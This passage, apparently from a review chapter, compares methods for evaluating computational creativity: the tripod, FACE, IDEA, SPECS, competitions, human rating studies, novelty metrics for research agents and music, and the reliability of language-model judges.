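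Colton requires only that an audience perceive the three qualities in the program. This makes the test practical because nobody has to decide whether a machine can really appreciate a poem. But a program can easily create that impression, for instance by printing a sentence of praise for each word it chose. Language models explain their choices fluently whether or not the explanations are true. A safer test of appreciation would be to give the program a mixture of good and bad drafts and see whether it chooses the ones that readers prefer.

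### FACE and the parts of a creative act

Pease and Colton, in *Computational Creativity Theory*, offer a more detailed description of what a program has done. Their FACE model divides a creative act into four aspects:

- Framing is information that puts the work in context, such as its history or the motive behind it.
- An aesthetic is a measure of how good a product or process is.
- A concept is the idea that the work follows, such as the rule that a picture must also make sense upside down.
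- An expression is an instance of the concept, such as one of these pictures.

Each aspect can be an item or a method for producing such items, which gives eight parts. An act needs only one of the eight to count, provided it produces something new, even a single brush stroke. Pease and Colton chose this low threshold to avoid arguing about how sophisticated an act has to be.

They illustrate the model with the prime numbers:

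| Aspect | Method | Item |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Ways of finding theorems about primes | The theorems, which connect primes to the rest of number theory |
| Aesthetic | Ways of judging concepts in number theory, such as by how many fields use them | The judgement that primes are valuable |
| Concept | Ways of finding new concepts in number theory | The concept of a prime number |
| Expression | Procedures for testing whether a number is prime | Particular numbers, with a verdict on each |

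This helps divide the credit between a program and its programmer. If a programmer supplies the definition of a prime and a way to test for it, and the program lists the primes up to a million, the program has produced only expressions. If the program came up with the concept of a prime on its own, as a program like HR might, it has contributed considerably more.

The example also shows that the parts are hard to apply consistently, so two analysts could easily sort the same act differently. Pease and Colton define the aesthetic item as a measure, but the table gives a verdict reached using a measure and lists the measure itself in the column for methods.

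Pease and Colton emphasise methods because most of the field discussed only finished artefacts. They retell the story of a class told to add up the numbers from 1 to 100. One boy wrote the numbers forwards and then backwards underneath, which gave 100 pairs that each added up to 101, so the answer was half of 10,100, or 5,050. (They name the boy as Leonhard Euler, but the story is usually told about Carl Friedrich Gauss.) The other pupils also got 5,050, by laborious addition, so judging the answers alone would give every pupil the same mark.

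FACE describes which parts a program performed but doesn't measure how well it performed them, so counting the parts would be a poor way to rank programs. AlphaGo's move 37 involved only one part, an expression, while a program that invented a pointless concept and a silly way of judging it would have performed more.

### IDEA and its ideal audience

Pease and Colton designed a second model, IDEA, to describe the effect of a creative act. It stands for the iterative development-execution-appreciation cycle, in which programmers build software and show its output to an audience.

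One half of the model assesses how far the software has developed by comparing its creative acts with those its programmer performed while building it and with those of other people in the field. This comparison requires knowing what the programmer knew and what the program was given. For a trained model, that is as hard to establish as the inspiring set.

The other half concerns the audience. The model uses how much each person likes the act and how much time they are prepared to spend interpreting it. Pease and Colton define several kinds of impact from these two quantities. An act is shocking if people tend to dislike it instantly, and an acquired taste if they tend to spend a long time on it and end up liking it. It splits opinion if some people like it and others don't.

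Recording each person's response is more informative than taking an average. Suppose four people rate two pieces of music from −1 (hate) to 1 (love). They all give the first piece 0, while the second gets 0.9, 0.9, −0.9 and −0.9. Both pieces average 0, even though everyone was indifferent to the first and felt strongly about the second.

The model assumes an ideal audience whose members can assess both quantities perfectly, which real listeners can't do. Their liking changes with their mood and company, and they seldom know in advance how long a piece will hold their attention. A paid volunteer will usually listen for as long as the experiment requires, so the time measured would reflect the instructions. An acquired taste may take months to develop, but most experiments last less than an hour. A music service could record how often people return to a piece, but some of them will only be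 playing it in the background. Jordanous noted in *Should we pursue SOTA in Computational Creativity?* (2022) that nobody had yet used IDEA.

### SPECS and the improvising programs

The Standardised Procedure for Evaluating Creative Systems (SPECS) doesn't prescribe a fixed list of qualities. Jordanous (2012), in *Evaluating computational creativity*, designed it after surveying 75 papers and finding little systematic evaluation. It has three steps:

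1. State what creativity means, both in general and in the system's domain.
2. Turn this definition into standards that a system should meet.
3. Test the system against each standard and report the results.

For the general part of the definition, Jordanous recommends 14 components drawn from an analysis of texts about creativity written between 1950 and 2009. Jordanous used statistics to find words associated with creativity, grouped them by meaning with the help of software, and then inspected the groups. The components include originality; value; domain competence; intention and emotional involvement; and social interaction and communication.

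This method captures a wide range of opinion without requiring anyone to choose among theories. But it reflects what people have written about creativity, and they have mostly written about human creativity. Judges may therefore have to rate a program's emotional involvement, which is strange if the program composes at random. Jordanous recognises that the use of the word "creativity" changes over time and that the components may need updating.

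The main case study compared three programs that improvise music: GenJam by Al Biles, Voyager by George Lewis, and Jordanous's own GAmprovising. Jordanous surveyed a group of mostly musicians and improvisers to find out which components matter in improvisation. Together they mentioned all 14 components, and social interaction, communication and intention proved especially important. Judges then rated the programs on each component from 0 to 10, and Jordanous weighted the ratings by the components' importance. Each judge had time to assess only two programs, so differences in the programs' scores could partly reflect how generous their judges were.

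The weights can decide which program ranks first. In this invented example, two programs have ratings for just two components:

| | Originality | Social interaction | Equal weights | Social interaction counts three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program X | 9 | 4 | 6.5 | 5.25 |
| Program Y | 5 | 7 | 6.0 | 6.5 |

Program X scores higher with equal weights, but program Y scores higher if social interaction matters more, as it may in a jazz band. SPECS requires the evaluator to publish the definition and the weights, so someone who disagrees can recalculate the result. The separate ratings are also more useful to a programmer than the total. The programmer of X would learn that the program needs to respond better to the other players.

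In a second case study, judges gave their first impressions of five systems that generated collages, poems, images, stories and soundtracks, all presented at the field's 2011 conference. Comparing systems across domains is less reliable, since a 7 for a soundtrack's value may not mean the same as a 7 for a poem's.

### Comparing five evaluation methods

Jordanous (2014), in *Stepping Back to Progress Forwards*, used the improvisation study to evaluate the evaluation methods themselves. It set five criteria:

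- Correctness: do the results accurately reflect the system's creativity?
- Usefulness: do they help someone understand and improve the system?
- Faithfulness: does the method measure creativity, and not something else?
- Usability: is the method easy to apply?
- Generality: does it work for many kinds of system?

The five methods were SPECS with the 14 components, the tripod, FACE, Ritchie's criteria and a survey that asked people how creative the systems were. The assessors were experts in programs that improvise. Biles assessed all five methods, Lewis had time for only SPECS and the tripod, and Bob Keller, who works on a related program, Impro-Visor, commented on all five. Jordanous presented the methods in random order and hid their names. The assessors rated each method's correctness and usefulness before they learned how it worked.

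| Method | Correctness | Usefulness | Faithfulness | Usability | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPECS | Quite correct | Extremely useful | Extremely faithful or neutral | Quite easy, but with a steep learning curve | Disagreement |
| Tripod | Completely or quite correct | Extremely useful | Disagreement | Very easy | Disagreement |
| FACE | Completely correct | Neutral | Neutral | Quite easy | Neutral |
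| Ritchie's criteria | Quite correct | Quite useful | Quite faithful | Neutral | Neutral |
| Opinion survey | Neutral | Nothing new learned | Quite faithful | Quite easy | Quite general |

Biles and Keller also ranked the methods overall:

| Place | Biles | Keller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | SPECS | Ritchie's criteria |
| 2 | Tripod | SPECS |
| 3 | Ritchie's criteria | FACE |
| 4 | Opinion survey | Opinion survey |
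| 5 | FACE | Tripod |

The rank correlation between these two lists is only 0.1, so the two experts hardly agreed. However, both put SPECS in the top two and the opinion survey fourth.

Some survey participants admitted rating how well the systems played instead of how creative they were, and several asked for a definition of creativity. Jordanous concludes that popular opinion is not a reliable "ground truth" for checking the other methods.

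Jordanous identifies further problems with these methods. The tripod leaves out social interaction and communication, which are important in improvisation, and can't accommodate extra qualities. Ritchie's criteria can't assess a system that produces no tangible output. SPECS produces a large amount of feedback, which takes time to collect and digest. None of the tripod, FACE or Ritchie's criteria requires independent judges, so researchers can end up evaluating their own systems.

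This comparison is more useful for practical advice than for ranking the evaluation methods. It had only three assessors, all from one branch of music, and two of them were assessing verdicts on their own programs. Jordanous, who ran the comparison, also invented SPECS and built one of the three programs. Ritchie's criteria were probably judged more harshly than they should have been, because the assessors received 18 yes-or-no verdicts when they could have received 18 scores.

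### Ranking systems by best performance

In much of AI research, a new system has to beat the state of the art (SOTA), meaning the best existing result on a standard test. Jordanous cites guidance for reviewers at a major AI conference, under which this comparison is necessary in about 95% of cases. Researchers in computational creativity have mostly avoided ranking their systems this way.

Jordanous argues that computational creativity is now mature enough to try competitions on shared tasks. Without a shared test, it is hard to tell which music generator is best or whether a new one is an improvement, and people fall back on subjective impressions. Rankings could also make the field's papers more credible to other AI researchers, who often accept claims of creativity in music or language systems with little evaluation. Jordanous suggests an annual competition in which the people who propose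 each task also propose how to score it. Similar competitions in music analysis, language processing and generating settlements in the game Minecraft have attracted new researchers.

Jordanous recommends rankings only as a supplement to fuller evaluation, for several reasons. Creative systems can excel in many different ways, and no single test covers them all. Rankings might lead researchers to publish a series of tiny improvements and reviewers to reject original systems that score slightly lower. Human judging takes a lot of volunteers' time. Treating a score as a target can also distort the work, by Goodhart's law.

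Jordanous also suggests that an imperfect measure may be good enough, noting that text generators improved rapidly while researchers evaluated them with BLEU, a score borrowed from machine translation. This is weak support, because larger models and more data could explain the progress. And because BLEU counts word sequences shared with reference texts, a poem unlike any of them would score badly. A ranking would be more convincing for tasks with a clear purpose, such as writing a pun on a given word, than for poetry in general.

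### What human raters can tell us

Most of these methods rely on people's ratings, which researchers have often collected carelessly. *Human Evaluation of Creative NLG Systems* (Hämäläinen and Alnajjar, 2021) examined 23 papers from 2020 on programs that generate language, 12 from computational creativity and 11 from language processing. The usual method was a questionnaire with a five-point scale. Fifteen of the papers didn't explain the choice of questions. Many studies had only three to five raters for each text, and none reported testing its questionnaire in advance.

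The wording and format of a question can change the result. In one of the 23 papers, people rated Finnish poems in the standard language and in dialect, and the standard versions scored higher on every quality. But when people saw the two versions side by side, they more often associated the dialect version with originality and creativity. The rating scale may have penalised unfamiliar dialects. A researcher who had used only one format would not have seen that the other contradicted it.

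Hämäläinen and Alnajjar recommend asking about what the program was built to do. Their example is the pun "Becoming a vegetarian is a big missed steak". People might find this funny for many reasons, so it is better to ask whether it is funny because "missed steak" sounds like "mistake". A high score would then show that the pun-making worked. Hämäläinen and Alnajjar found that almost none of the 23 studies included lessons from the ratings about how to improve the program.

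### Measuring creativity in automated research

It is easier to measure value in research than in poetry when an experiment can show whether an idea worked. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Creativity of Frontier LLMs in Automated Research*, had six language models try to improve a program that trains another language model. Each made 100 attempts. An agent kept a change if it improved the trained model's predictions and discarded it otherwise. The study used four measures:

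- Value is the share of changes that the agent kept.
- Exact novelty is the share of changes that the agent had not already tried with the same settings.
- Variable novelty is the share that altered a variable, or a combination of variables, that the agent had not altered before.
- Historical novelty is the share of ideas that the agent's reasoning did not attribute to a specific outside source, such as a paper.

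For example, if an agent sets the learning rate to 0.01 and later to 0.02, both changes count toward exact novelty, but only the first counts toward variable novelty.

| Model | Variable novelty | Exact novelty | Historical novelty | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 48% | 96% | 90% | 22% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 42% | 96% | 90% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40% | 91% | not available | 24% |
| GLM-5.2 | 39% | 90% | 85% | 23% |
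| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31% | 84% | 94% | 23% |
| GPT-5.5 | 22% | 96% | not available | 28% |

The models differed most in variable novelty. GPT-5.5 scored lowest because it tended to alter the same variables as in its previous attempt, which it did 64 times. DeepSeek V4 Pro switched variables often, but it also scored low because it returned to old ones 60 times. A single creativity score would hide this difference, which a theory of creative agents should explain.

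Zhao and colleagues found that models with higher variable novelty tended to achieve larger overall improvements (r = 0.79). With only six models, however, the result isn't statistically significant (p = 0.063), and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.98. They also found that changes to new variables made up 37% of attempts but produced 63% of the total improvement. Timing could partly explain this, because an agent's first attempts necessarily involve new variables, and the first improvements to an untuned program are usually the easiest. Comparing new and familiar variables at the same stage of the search would be a fairer test.

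Two of the other measures have misleading names. "Value" counts a tiny improvement the same as a large one, and models that scored higher on it tended to improve the program less overall (r = −0.63, also not significant). "Historical novelty" depends on what the agent mentions, so an agent that remembered an idea from a paper and used it without saying so would get credit for a historically new idea.

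*InsightPro* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares agents' ideas with other people's work by giving systems the literature from before a certain date and checking whether they propose the main ideas of 69 later papers. For the best system, one model judge found a matching or closely related mechanism for 21% of the papers, and another for 11%. As with Ritchie's criterion for reproducing known work, success shows that a system can reach good ideas, but a system that succeeded only at this test would never be ahead of human researchers. The models that generated the ideas may also have seen some of the papers in training.

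### Measuring creativity in AI music

*Evaluating AI Musical Creativity* proposes more than 20 measures for music, grouped under Boden's headings of value, surprise and novelty. The measures require a model of the listener's experience. The paper approximates this with music released from 50 years before the listener's birth to the present, plus some enduring classics. For a 25-year-old born in 2000, the date range is 1950 to 2025.

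Surprise is the easiest of the three to calculate. It is the surprisal of each note, chord or rhythm given what came before. If a listener expects a phrase in C major to end on a C major chord with probability 1/2, that ending carries 1 bit of surprise, while an A minor chord with probability 1/32 carries 5 bits. Similar measures cover changes in rhythm and tone colour. Novelty is the distance between a numerical representation of the piece and those of the pieces in the training set, either on average or to the nearest one.

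Boden also describes deeper kinds of surprise, as when an unexpected idea turns out to fit what we already knew, or when it changes the rules of music. The proposal includes a formula for the first kind. According to the proposal, however, current systems can't supply what the formula needs, and the second kind can't be measured directly.

The measurement of value is the weakest part. One measure places each moment of a piece on two scales, from negative to positive emotion and from calm to excited, and takes the average distance from neutral. Distressing noise that stayed at −0.8 for emotion and 0.6 for excitement would score 1.0, twice as much as a pleasant song that stayed at 0.3 and 0.4. The emotions are also difficult to estimate. An earlier model explained 58% of the variation in excitement but only 28% of the variation in how positive the emotion was.

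The proposal sensibly keeps the measures separate, since the weights for combining them into one score would be arbitrary. It doesn't test them against listeners. Until someone does, the measures are useful mainly for describing how two pieces differ (one might have surprising harmonies over a predictable rhythm, for example), and can't show which is more creative.

### How far model judges agree with people

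Human ratings are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models as judges instead. How well this works depends on the model and the task.

In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) compared 100 human stories from an internet forum with 100 stories by five language models. They collected 441 evaluations from 115 people, who rated the stories from 1 to 5 on creativity and ten related qualities. The automated judge was Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model.

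| Average creativity rating | Human stories | AI stories |
|---|---|---|
| Human readers | 3.16 | 3.27 |
| Model judge | 4.90 | 5.00 |

The readers saw no significant difference in creativity, while Llama gave every AI story a 5, the top mark. Llama wrote none of the stories, so it can't have been favouring its own writing, but it may favour the style that language models share. Its identical scores also can't be used to pick the best AI story. On the human stories, the rank correlation between its ratings and the readers' was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise.

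Standard formulas did no better. The Creativity Index, which adds up L-uniqueness scores for several lengths of word sequence, correlated at only 0.07 with readers' ratings of creativity.

Some of this disagreement probably comes from the human ratings. Each story had about two raters, so the averages were noisy, and even a perfect judge would not have matched them closely. Most readers were Italian and could choose to read in Italian, and the Italian versions of the human stories were machine translations. Tutone and colleagues also tested only one judge, and stronger models are now available.

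Models have also done poorly at judging scientific ideas. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, which used 25,139 expert ratings and models from 2025, no model's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the experts'. Two of the models rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the scientists' own, which the expert ratings did not support.

A more recent result is better. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 agreed with human annotators on which of two research proposals was more original in 43 of 60 cases, compared with about 30 expected from guessing. The study left out ties and used a different task, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from a better model.

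Model judges can also use the same scale differently. When Liu and colleagues had two models rate the importance of the same research proposals, GPT-6 Astra gave an average of 4.18 out of 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 gave 3.26, although both ranked the system that wrote the proposals first among 11. One judge's score therefore means little by itself, and researchers should compare only scores from the same judge.

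*Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, finds that language models used as judges agree well with people when ranking story-writing systems but only weakly or moderately about single stories. Averaging explains much of this difference. If a judge's random error is about 1 point per story, the random error in its average over 100 stories is about 0.1. But averaging doesn't remove a consistent bias, so a judge that prefers AI prose may be adequate for comparing two language models and useless for comparing a language model with a novelist.

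Model judges may also apply a different standard than people do. *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity* (2026) reports that models give more weight to novelty than to usefulness. Information about context changed people's ratings but barely affected the models'. An evaluator who cares about a particular audience, as SPECS requires, should therefore check the model's ratings against a sample from that audience before relying on them.

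### Choosing a method

The choice depends on what the evaluator wants to know:

| Question | Method | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Is the output new, typical and good? | Ritchie's criteria | How much of the work the program did |
| Does the program seem skilful, appreciative and imaginative? | Tripod | Whether the impression is accurate |
| Which parts of the creative act did the program perform? | FACE | How well it performed them |
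| Do people love it, hate it or disagree about it? | IDEA, with a real audience | How an ideal audience would respond |
| Is the system creative by a stated definition, and where is it weak? | SPECS | Whether the definition is right |
| What do people think of the system? | Opinion survey | Whether they are judging creativity or quality |
| Which system does best on a shared task? | Competition | Strengths that the scoring leaves out |
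| How widely does a research agent search? | Variable novelty | Whether its ideas are new to science |
| How do two pieces of music differ? | Measures of surprise and novelty | Which one listeners will value |
| Which of several similar systems is better, at low cost? | Model judge, checked against people | Whether one particular work is creative |
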